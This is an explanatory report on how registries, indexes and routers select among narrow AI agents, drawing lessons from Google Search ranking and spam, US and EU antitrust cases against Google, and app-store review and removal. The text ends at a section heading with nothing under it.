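# Routing and Indexing Layers as a Point of Control in Markets of Narrow AI Agents

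## How requests reach a specialised agent, and who decides

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software or buying something. A narrow agent does one kind of task, because its developer built it that way or because its owner permits nothing else. When thousands of narrow agents are available, a person with a request seldom knows which one to use, so another system, the routing and indexing layer, has to find the candidates, rank them and pick one. It ranks other people's products, as a search engine does, and it may refuse to list them, as an app store does. Unlike either, it often sends the request to the agent it picked without anyone looking at the list.

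Descriptions of this layer use four terms that are easy to confuse. A registry is a list in which developers publish agents under a name and an owner. An index is a searchable collection of agent descriptions that supplies the candidates for a request. A router chooses which candidate receives the request. A store is a registry whose operator also reviews the agents, decides how to present them to users and often takes a share of the revenue. One company can run all four, or they can belong to companies that have never dealt with each other.

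### One request, from listing to removal

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), uses the task of producing a financial report on a company as an example. Suppose an analyst gives this task to agent A, an assistant, which takes a user's request and may pass parts of it to other agents. A has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code on them to find trends, and A writes up the result. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The example starts after A has found the other three agents, and much of the process by which A finds an agent such as C takes place before the analyst makes a request.

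C's developer first has to publish it, for example in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. A tool is a software function that an agent can call, accompanied by a text description, and the registry lists the servers that offer such tools. Publishers must authenticate before they list anything, and how they do so determines which names they can use. Someone who signs in with a GitHub account gets names that contain that account, and someone who controls a web domain gets names under that domain. This lets the registry's operator turn away impostors, but it doesn't show whether C reads a balance sheet correctly. Model Context Protocol (2025) described the registry's entries at launch as self-reported.

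Admission review means the checks an operator makes before it lists an agent or server. An operator's power to block is greatest here, since an agent that fails never reaches the ranking. An operator could also favour its own agents by approving them with little scrutiny. Registries differ widely in how much they check. The Model Context Protocol registry checks who owns a name and leaves the security scanning of server code to others. Marketplaces and companies' private registries are meant to take its list and filter it for their own users.

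The developer could also skip the registry and wait for a crawler. The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (ARD; Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) has developers put a machine-readable file on their own website, which search services then crawl and index. Microsoft, Google, GoDaddy, Hugging Face and others are developing this open design. The file can include a few sample requests that the agent suits. Search services use these requests in ranking, so the developer, who has the most to gain from a high rank, writes part of the evidence for it.

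Now the analyst's request arrives. A could in principle read the description of every tool in existence before choosing, but a language model can take in only so much text at once, so ARD moves the search into a separate service. Such a service may turn texts into embeddings, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a request with embedding *q* and an agent description with embedding *k*, a common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

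cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

The value is usually close to 0 for unrelated texts and approaches 1 for near-matches. A request to extract net income from annual reports should score high against C's description and low against a flight-booking agent's. The operator sees the request at this point and, across many users, learns what people are looking for. The operator can block C by leaving it out of the index. A can also narrow the search, for instance to agents whose listing includes a particular security audit.

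A search under ARD returns a ranked list, by default of at most ten entries, each with a score from 0 to 100. Bu and colleagues specify that the score measures relevance and that nobody may treat it as a rating of trust or safety. They leave the formula to each search service. An operator can favour an agent most quietly through this scoring, because C's developer cannot easily tell whether a rival ranked higher because it matched better or because the operator promoted it. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* openly acknowledges this power: "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." Microsoft considers this an advantage of the design, since a company searching for internal tools needs different answers from a member of the public.

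In the design of AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project whose agent directory follows ARD, the application that made the request chooses an agent from the directory's list. AGNTCY's simplified sample program goes down the list in order, skips any entry whose provenance it cannot verify, and calls the first one that works. If the check on the publisher's identity fails, the program only prints a warning. Although the application formally makes the choice, a program like this gives the job to whichever verifiable agent the directory listed first.

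A then calls C directly, in whatever protocol C uses. AGNTCY's directory takes no part in the call and never receives the filings or the figures. A router that forwards the request, by contrast, can read what passes through it, refuse it, send it elsewhere or charge for it. Much of what the layer can do for safety depends on whether its operator carries the traffic, because an operator that only answers searches knows what A was looking for but can't see what C did.

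Finally, suppose C turns out to be faulty. Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers do not remove a server for being buggy or having a security vulnerability. They can manually take down a malicious one, but they normally mark it "deleted" and leave its entry readable, and the services that copied the list decide whether to drop it too. Assistants that found C earlier are even harder to reach, so delisting it may cut off new customers but leave existing ones connected. In *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, a working draft by engineers at Ericsson, Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that most systems in which a client fetches a description from the agent's own host cannot notify earlier clients of a change.

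### Why the work might be split among many agents

The machinery for routing requests matters only if capability comes from many agents. The best-known early case for expecting that is Eric Drexler's model of "Comprehensive AI Services", set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed looking at the services AI systems provide, including the service of developing new services, whereas most earlier writers on advanced AI had imagined a single mind pursuing goals. Companies do things no individual could by dividing labour among specialists, and the division works because bodies of knowledge such as organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other. A single system that handled both fields would have to reproduce the division inside itself, where nobody could inspect it.

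Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile covering part of it. Broad services are large tiles, and gaps are tasks that no service covers yet. A system shows general intelligence when it can match any task to a service, or commission a new service to fill a gap. Drexler suggested doing the matching with the embedding method described above, and pointed out that the online retailer Alibaba was already using it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. On this model, narrow services together provide general intelligence only if a router matches tasks to them.

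Large language models have weakened one part of Drexler's 2019 argument. He found it "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean" across the whole range of human knowledge, but one model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Specialisation remains, but much of it now consists of fine-tuning, instructions and permissions added to a general model.

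Tomašev and colleagues revived the idea in December 2025 as the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system able to do any task that humans routinely do. Under the hypothesis, a network of agents may reach this level before any single agent does, by passing tasks to whichever member has the right skill or tool. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks. It might even happen without a central coordinator, provided that agents can find each other in repositories or buy skills in a market. Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned that nobody might notice the change, so they propose a governed market with several layers of safeguards.

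Its economic argument is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. This demand, it argues, supports a large number of specialised agents. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialist might still undercut them slightly. Progress would then depend less on building one model that does everything and more on building routers.

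But a general model may do most of the tasks itself. The paper's argument rests partly on how uneven models were when it was written. Most could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but newer models can complete much longer ones. Prices are also falling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and they cite studies in which the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fivefold to thirteenfold a year.

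A made-up case shows why this hurts the argument. Suppose a task costs $1 on a general model and 10 cents on a specialist, and both prices fall fourfold a year. The specialist saves 90 cents today but less than 6 cents in two years. It still costs a tenth as much as the general model, but finding, checking and paying a stranger's agent has its own costs, and at some point those exceed the saving. A firm that runs the task ten million times will still care about 6 cents, though most users won't. Tomašev and colleagues concede a version of this point when they say that the network stays sparse if agents remain costly to deploy.

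Price alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a market of narrow agents, and security is a better one. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, argue that no single agent in a company should have private user data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication all at once, because that combination exposes the data to theft. Splitting the work among agents keeps these apart, however cheap the general model becomes, but it can reduce performance. In the experiments they cite, several agents suit tasks with parallel parts or distinct roles, while one agent may do better where success depends on sequential reasoning or on keeping the whole context together. The analyst's report involves both kinds of work. Ownership is another reason to expect narrow agents, because no general model, however capable, can sell an airline seat or query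 a subscription database without going through the company that controls it.

Current products fit this last picture best. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a directory of outside apps. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, offers a search tool through which an assistant can reach thousands of applications, MCP servers and skills (installable packages of instructions and files that teach an agent a task). According to Microsoft, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot comes with a small set of built-in tools and an expert user might connect dozens, while hundreds of thousands exist. GitHub's new "agent finder" searches for the right one when a request needs it. In each case a general assistant calls on narrow services, which is some way from a network where no member is general. Hyland and colleagues warn that if this kind of coordination requires a fully general agent with access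 to all information and tools, it brings back the single powerful system that the division of labour was supposed to avoid.

### Walled gardens and an open web of agents

Which agents may take part in a market is a separate question from how capable they are. If every consumer has an assistant and every business has an agent that deals with assistants, the market could be a walled garden, where one company decides which agents may take part. That company might give the assistant away free but let it talk only to approved businesses, much as phone makers do with apps. This gives users some protection, because the company can filter out frauds, set a minimum standard and even insure against an agent's mistakes. It also lets the company charge businesses heavily for access, and people may end up with separate assistants for work and home that cannot talk to each other.

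In an open web of agents, anyone's agent can join and deal with anyone else's. Assistants act like browsers, and business agents act like websites. If agents can find each other and negotiate cheaply, buyers and sellers have much less need for platforms such as Amazon or Expedia. But an open web has no gatekeeper to settle the questions that Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* treats as central: where the right capability is, which one to use, and how to verify that it is safe to connect to. In July 2026, Jimenez and colleagues found no standard way to discover an agent by its capability alone. Each existing attempt came from a single implementer, and their formats were incompatible.

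Even an open web with free entry would have a gatekeeper if most assistants consulted the same search service, and that service could sell the top places. Microsoft wants many competing discovery services, and compares ARD to the internet's domain name system, in which each organisation controls its own names within a shared system. GitHub's agent finder is built on ARD, an open specification, but searches either GitHub's own curated catalogue or a customer's private registry.

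### What would count as evidence

However the market develops, it is worth knowing whether the layer's operator can enforce safety, whether the layer concentrates power, and whether outsiders can manipulate it.

An operator's published policy is weak evidence of safety. Better evidence is how many harmful agents the operator let in, how long they stayed, and whether they were also removed for users who already had them. A large number of rejections is hard to interpret without some idea of what got through. If a rejected agent can reach users by another route, the operator's check protects only the users who don't use that route.

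An operator has less power if agents can reach users by another route, and a great deal if its refusal shuts an agent out of the market. Market share is some evidence of that power, but fees, how hard or expensive it is for users to switch, and what happens to businesses after a drop in rank are better evidence. Self-preferencing, where an intermediary favours its own products over rivals' in what it shows or chooses, is harder to establish. An operator's own agent may rank first because it is the best, so the evidence has to compare rank with quality.

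Gaming is the easiest to test in a laboratory. Researchers can change an agent's description or its place in the list, keep what it does the same, and count how often a model picks it. This can reveal position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. Researchers can also stage a Sybil attack, which uses many false identities to gain influence or reputation. Laboratory tests can prove that a trick is possible, but evidence that anyone finds it worth using has to come from real markets.

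Gaming does more damage when assistants make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that mistaken purchases by AI agents need not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. That condition fails if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces or a third party manipulates them. It could easily fail for a million assistants that rely on one router, since a trick that works on the router affects all of them.

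## Google Search: rankings, spam and market power

Google Search is the closest precedent for a router that a million assistants share. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's share of the world search market at about 90 percent. A spammer who can manipulate its ranking reaches most of the people who search, and a business that drops in the ranking has few other sources of search traffic. Google also runs shopping, travel and mapping services that compete with the sites it ranks.

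### PageRank and link farms

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described Google when it was still a prototype at Stanford University. Companies were already making money by manipulating search engines, often with text that the software could read but visitors never saw. Brin and Page wanted evidence from someone other than a site's owner, so they used links from other sites. Their PageRank formula treats each link as a vote. A vote counts for more if the linking page has a high score, and for less if that page links to many others.

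Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use a version in which the score of page A is

PR(A) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. Brin and Page explained the formula with an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. The damping factor *d*, usually 0.85, is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there. If every page has at least one link, the scores add up to 1 and the average page scores 1/*N*.

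The weakness is in the first term, which gives every page a small score just for existing. A page can pass most of that score on through its links, so someone who creates many pages can collect it all in one place. Suppose a spammer sets up *k* false pages that link only to a target page, and the target links back to each of them. No other site links to any of these pages. If *b* is the score of each false page and *t* the score of the target, then

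*b* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *dt*/*k*

*t* = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *dkb*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*t* = (1 + *dk*) / (*N*(1 + *d*))

With *d* = 0.85 and *k* = 100, the target scores 86/1.85, or about 46 times the average page. Each further false page adds the same amount, 0.46 of an average page's score, so a thousand pages would bring the target to about 460 times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that a spammer working alone can't do better by arranging the same pages differently. Their formulas imply that spammers who cooperate can do better, with two farms of 100 pages each lifting both targets to 86 times the average.

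A link farm is a Sybil attack. PageRank relies on the opinions of other site owners, and the spammer poses as many of them. Search engines combine PageRank with other signals, so a farm of 100 pages would not have lifted its target 46-fold in the actual results. But any agent registry that counts endorsements and makes accounts easy to create has the same weakness.

Brin and Page had already suggested a defence in which the bored surfer could jump only to a chosen group of pages. A link farm with no links from outside would then score zero, because its pages would start with nothing to pass on. They thought this could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible. But the search engine's operator has to choose the group, and that choice influences every score on the web, so the defence also gives the operator more power.

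### Spam and Google's updates

Spammers have since developed many other methods. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that tries to influence AI search answers, lists earlier research on botnets, private networks of blogs and promotional text planted on reputable websites. Google responds by changing its ranking, and outsiders can sometimes observe the results.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked search results for product reviews for about a year in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They took a first sample in August 2022 and repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period in which Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking. They chose product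 reviews because many review sites use affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader follows one and buys something. These commissions give a site a reason to seek a high rank whether or not its reviews are good.

Pages with affiliate links made up 29 percent of Google's results and 42 percent of Bing's, but only about 2 percent of a large collection of popular web pages. Some of that gap is to be expected, since the queries asked for reviews and honest reviewers use affiliate links too. The researchers therefore also sorted the most frequent sites by hand, and classed 9 percent of them as spam on Google, 23 percent on Bing and 31 percent on DuckDuckGo.

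Google's updates reduced spam. Two updates in August and September 2022 removed several spam sites from the results entirely, and later ones reduced the number of affiliate links again. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Outright spam sites usually disappeared quickly, while "review farms", which mass-produce shallow buying guides, often vanished after an update and later returned. By the end of the study, Google had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, but the text on the pages had become more repetitive on all three engines. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that neither the search engines nor the spammers were winning permanently.

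Several of the spam sites they describe started as apparently legitimate review pages and later switched to mass-produced spam. Others had probably changed hands or been hijacked. These sites would have passed a check at the time of listing, so an index that reviews a site or an agent only once can be exploited in the same way.

In March 2024 Google introduced rules against three practices that resemble what the study found: buying expired domains for their old reputation, producing content at scale to improve rankings, and "site reputation abuse", in which an established site hosts outsiders' content that benefits from the site's rank (*What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update*, 2024). The rule on scaled content applies whether people or machines do the writing.

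Websites written mostly by language models have become much more common. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a detector for such sites. It examines 15 pages per site, because judging a single page is unreliable, and wrongly flags about 0.12 percent of human-written sites. Mostly machine-written sites rose from 2.0 percent of those sampled from a public web archive in late 2022 to 20.9 percent in early 2026. The paper also reports results for 10,000 how-to queries sent to Bing in 2025. Of the sites in those results that the detector could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the queries returned at least one such site in the top 20. These figures are minimums because the detector misses text from the newest models.

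The machine-written sites sold goods and services more often than other sites, seemed to earn money from one-off visits, and often shared an owner. However, a machine-written page can be accurate and useful, and Bing's results may differ from Google's. The 100 false pages in the example above once took some work to write but now take almost none, so a ranking that relies on content being hard to produce gets weaker every year.

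Google is also making its results harder to monitor. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company found altered results on 8 percent of its pages, and another put the range at 5 to 20 percent depending on the provider. *User First Intelligence* was written by someone with an interest in the matter, the owner of an analytics business that depends on such data. Altering the results may well hinder spammers, who use trackers to see which tricks work, but it would also hinder a study like that of Bevendorff and colleagues, which relied on collecting results automatically.

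### How much rank affects people's choices

Manipulating search rankings is worthwhile only if a higher rank changes what people do. Click counts alone can't show that it does, since the top result may get more clicks because it is better. To isolate the effect of rank, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used a browser extension that rearranged search results at random. More than 80 volunteers used it in their everyday browsing for five months, making about 57,000 searches.

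When the extension moved Google's top result down one place without changing its content, that result lost 42 percent of its clicks. When the extension moved it down two places, it lost more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss averaged 66 percent on searches where Google normally shows such features. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but that estimate is rough because few of the volunteers used Bing.

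Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to measure what they call performative power, meaning how far a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Here, that is the largest change in clicks that any rearrangement could cause. The experiment tried only a few mild rearrangements, so it gives a lower limit on that change. It doesn't cover slower effects, such as a site that loses visitors for a year and then can't afford to maintain its content.

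A ranking's effect on clicks also differs from its effect on purchases. Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* separated the two using data the travel site Expedia had released on searches in which it showed hotels in random order. Of almost 10 million observations, about 4.5 million remained after Ursu removed faulty records. Hospitality Net reported in 2018 that a high rank caused people to look at a hotel but did not necessarily affect directly whether they bought. Rank influenced purchases mainly by affecting which hotels people considered.

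Expedia's customers could therefore correct a poor ranking to some extent, because they compared the hotels they opened before they paid. An AI assistant may skip this comparison. AI agents also have position biases, but even an unbiased program that calls the first working entry on a list, as AGNTCY's sample program does, never calls the second entry if the first one works. A narrow agent could therefore lose far more than 42 percent by dropping from first place to second.

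### Why people stay with Google

Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away". If that were true, its ranking would give it little power, because dissatisfied users would leave. Allcott and colleagues tested the claim on 2,354 American desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searching on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for up to two months after the experiment began.

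The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in that group chose Bing. On its own, this result suggests that people use Google because they prefer it and that the trouble of switching hardly matters.

Researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, after which they could choose freely. For $10, 58 percent of Google users accepted. A third of those who switched then kept Bing without further payment. Of the people who actively decided to stay, 66 percent said Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it. These users differed from the first group only in having tried Bing, so the difference between 1.2 percent and a third is mostly due to experience with a product that Google users had underestimated.

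A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent agreed. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, 46 percent of them were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38 percent said they preferred it, but 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or hadn't bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimated from these results that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive to their search engine. A default therefore keeps people who aren't paying attention, and it prevents the others from finding out what other search engines offer.

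For some of the people they had paid to use Bing, the researchers also reversed the order of its results, putting the most relevant last. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its market share in the group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. A drop that small could be due to chance in a sample of that size, though the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points. The federal court in Washington, in its antitrust ruling against Google, cited internal Google experiments indicating that a significant drop in quality would not cost the company much revenue. An operator that can put the best results last and keep most of its users could probably also keep them while slightly favouring its own products.

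Allcott and colleagues used the experiment to predict the effects of various remedies. Making people choose a search engine when they install Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with Bing. They suggest making Bing the default at first and having the browser ask people to choose after they have tried it. By their estimate, this would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

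The sample was richer and better educated than the American population, and it left out phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked for Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and another had consulted for Google. The finding about experience is the most useful for markets of agents, because people who never see which agents an assistant passed over have even less chance than search users, who can at least type in Bing's address, to learn that a rival is better.

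### United States v. Google

The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020 over the same defaults. Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and others about $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google held a monopoly in search and had maintained it illegally through these exclusive contracts, which kept rivals away from users. He did not hold that a large market share is illegal in itself.

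Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025. He rejected the government's requests that Google sell Chrome and stop paying for defaults. Google may keep paying Apple and others, but may no longer make the contracts exclusive. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some of its records of what users search for and click on, and supply them with search results for a time.

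By then, people were asking chatbots questions they once would have typed into a search engine. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He saw AI companies as a more serious threat to Google than any ordinary search engine had been for years, which was one reason for his restraint. He also wanted to stop Google from doing with AI what it had done with search, so the ban on exclusive contracts covers its Gemini assistant. For example, Google may not make a phone maker's licence for the Play Store depend on installing Gemini. In December 2025 he limited default agreements for search or AI apps to one year, so that rivals can bid for the position regularly.

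Allcott and colleagues' findings suggest that the data-sharing order will do little for Bing. Using Bing's internal records, they estimated that access to Google's search and click data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's results from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, though they call this estimate speculative. A newer AI company with little data of its own might gain more than Bing, which already has a large search engine. Their evidence gives more support to the one-year limit, since a rival that wins the default for a year gets users to try its product, but Google can outbid almost any rival every year.

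MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the federal government is asking the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. State governments want to ban Google from paying to be the default on phones. Without a ban, they say in a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Google wants the whole verdict overturned. It mainly argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

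The appeals court has not yet ruled. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked it to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. Google and the government are still arguing in the lower court about what the existing order requires. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, notes that in September 2026 a second judge, who had found that Google monopolised advertising technology, also declined to break up the company. Vaheesan, who works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases, considers the remedies far too mild for the offences. Six years after the first lawsuit, Google still owns everything it owned then and can still pay to be the default search engine.

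### Google Shopping and the Digital Markets Act

While the American case concerned how Google reaches its users, European regulators have concentrated on what it shows them. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under EU competition law for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had changed its algorithm in a way that pushed rival comparison sites down the ordinary results, often by several places, while giving its own service an eye-catching box that rivals could not use. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed their experiment around this pair of changes, and their 66 percent figure suggests how large the combined effect can be.

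Google appealed twice and lost its final appeal in 2024, seven years after the fine. A small comparison site that depends on search traffic may not survive that long. By 2024 the EU had passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for a few very large companies. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if its services are an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Unlike in an ordinary antitrust case, the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove each time that a practice harmed competition. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

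Article 6(5) of the DMA bans gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. This makes self-preferencing somewhat easier to prove. Google can argue that its flight search deserves first place because it is the best, but quality doesn't explain why it gets a special display that no rival can have, however good.

The European Commission designated Alphabet, Google's parent company, as a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the rules applied to it from March 7, 2024. Google submitted a compliance report that day. The Commission opened proceedings less than three weeks later and told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be breaking the rule. Google replied that its existing measures were enough, but the Commission decided on July 23, 2026 that they were not. Its decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), finds that Google Search favours Alphabet's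 services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

The fine for this was €460 million. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commission gave Google 60 days to treat competing services fairly or face penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The Commission moved faster under the new law than under the old one, but it still took more than two years from opening proceedings to reach a decision on a practice it had already fined once. Rules for agent markets would have to work on products that change completely in that time.

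Competition law can also conflict with efforts to reduce spam. In November 2025 the Commission opened a DMA investigation into Google's policy on site reputation abuse, because publishers said the policy demoted them for carrying commercial partners' content, an ordinary source of income. Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* calls the investigation misguided and notes that a German court dismissed a similar complaint, finding the policy reasonable and consistently applied. Bevendorff and colleagues found magazines ranking well with low-quality review sections, and readers gain if those sections drop. But Google also limits how a newspaper can earn money when it decides which of the newspaper's articles count as abuse.

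### Warnings, demotion and removal

Google can protect users from a bad page by warning about it, ranking it lower or removing it from the index. In each case the page stays online, and anyone with the address can still open it.

Warnings have the weakest record. Google used to put a banner above some results warning that they might not be very good, mainly on searches for which little reliable material exists. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) took 301 queries that had produced the banner and ran each one about every four and a half hours for two weeks. The banner came and went for the same query, so two people could search for the same thing on the same day and only one would see it. In a later round of searches the banners were gone, although many of the queries still returned poor results. Google appeared to have dropped the feature. The three core updates and two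 spam updates that Google completed during the study barely changed the average quality of the sites in the results.

Demotion reduces how many people see a page. If the top result loses 42 percent of its clicks when it drops one place, a page that falls to the second page of results should lose nearly all of them. How much harm this prevents depends on how people find the page. Someone who searches for "best headphones" isn't looking for a particular worthless review and will probably click on something else if it isn't there. But some people are already looking for a harmful page. One query in the banner study combined the conspiracy theory QAnon with the name of a particular source, and it led to QAnon material in every round. People who type such a query may well keep scrolling, or go straight to the site.

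Removal from the index works best against sites that depend on search traffic. Most of the review spam sites that Bevendorff and colleagues identified had stopped working by the end of their study. They could not tell why each site had stopped, though a ranking update seems the most likely cause. A spam site without visitors earns no commissions, so its owner has little reason to keep it running. A site that gets its visitors from social media, email or private groups does not depend on Google in this way, and a site that Google drops may still do well on other search engines. In the same study, Bing and DuckDuckGo often returned two to five times as many spam pages as Google.

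Publishers can also move offending articles to a new domain. Under Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), this is unlikely to break the rule again if the new domain has no established reputation and the publisher follows the other spam policies. The articles lose the high rank they got from the old site's reputation, but readers can still find them. That result is sensible for shallow product reviews but would be poor for malicious software, because a single download can do the damage.

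These studies count pages, clicks and banners, but none measures whether users lost money or believed something false. There is good evidence that Google's penalties reduce exposure, at least to commercial spam, but only indirect evidence that they reduce harm. An agent index might protect users better than Google can, because an assistant that can search only one index cannot reach a removed agent by entering its address or using another search engine. For the same reason, an agent removed by mistake would lose all customers who rely on such assistants.

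## The Apple and Google app stores: review, fees and removal

An iPhone app that Apple rejects usually can't reach anyone, because in most countries the App Store is the only place the public can get iPhone apps. By contrast, people can still visit a web page that Google drops from its index. Google Play, the main store for Android phones, has less control than the App Store because Android also lets people install apps from rival stores or from files they find themselves, which is often called sideloading. Comparing the two systems therefore shows how much it matters whether developers have another way to reach users.

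### How a store admits, removes and disables apps

Developers open an account and prove who they are before submitting an app. Automated tools and human reviewers then check the app for malicious code, misuse of personal data and features that don't work. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and keeps checking after publication. Reviewers also enforce the store's commercial rules, so they can reject an app for using a payment system that the store doesn't allow as well as for stealing passwords.

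Phones enforce the store's decision through code signing. The developer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for the app file, and the phone uses a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file since. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, explain that nearly all Android developers vouch for their own keys. Such a signature proves that an update comes from whoever made the original, which stops a stranger from replacing a banking app with a fake, but it doesn't prove who the developer is or that anyone reviewed the app. An iPhone will run an app only if the certificate behind its signature comes from Apple.

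After approval, a store can delist an app, which stops new downloads but usually leaves installed copies working. Apple can also revoke a developer's certificate, which stops the apps that depend on it from opening. It did this to Facebook in January 2019 because Facebook had used a certificate meant for its own staff to give outsiders an app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped working as well. On Android, a built-in scanner called Play Protect can warn about or block harmful apps, including those installed from outside Google Play.

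Apple reports in *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) that it blocked 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the alternatives it has approved. Search engine operators and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry have no comparable power over what they list.

### Rejected apps and banned accounts

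Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million of them, including 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. It closed 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud and turned away another 138,000 applicants. That year Google kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

Both companies reject a lot, but these counts don't show how much they miss or how dangerous the rejected submissions were. Apple attributes 443,000 rejections to privacy violations, 371,000 to spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden features. These make up less than half the total, and the other submissions could have been rejected for problems ranging from fraud to a broken button. Apple also counts submissions rather than apps, so one app rejected three times may count as three rejections.

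Trends in these counts are also hard to interpret. Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google presents its recent figures as a sign that its defences discourage bad developers. The number of fake customer accounts that Apple blocked rose from 711 million to 1.1 billion in a year, according to heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers*, and Apple presents that increase as proof of vigilance. Either company's count could change because the number of attackers changed or because the company got better or worse at catching them.

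Apple says that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and were then changed to commit fraud. That is about one for every 20 new apps it rejected. Apple doesn't report how long these apps were available or how much money their users lost. The apps exploited the same weakness as the review sites that earned a good rank on Google and later switched to spam.

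The volume of submissions limits how closely reviewers can examine each one. Apple has said that its review team has about 500 people. If the team is still that size, each reviewer must handle more than 70 submissions per working day, or about one every seven minutes. Software now does part of the review, but AI tools also help developers write and submit more apps.

### How the safest store delivers most of the bad apps

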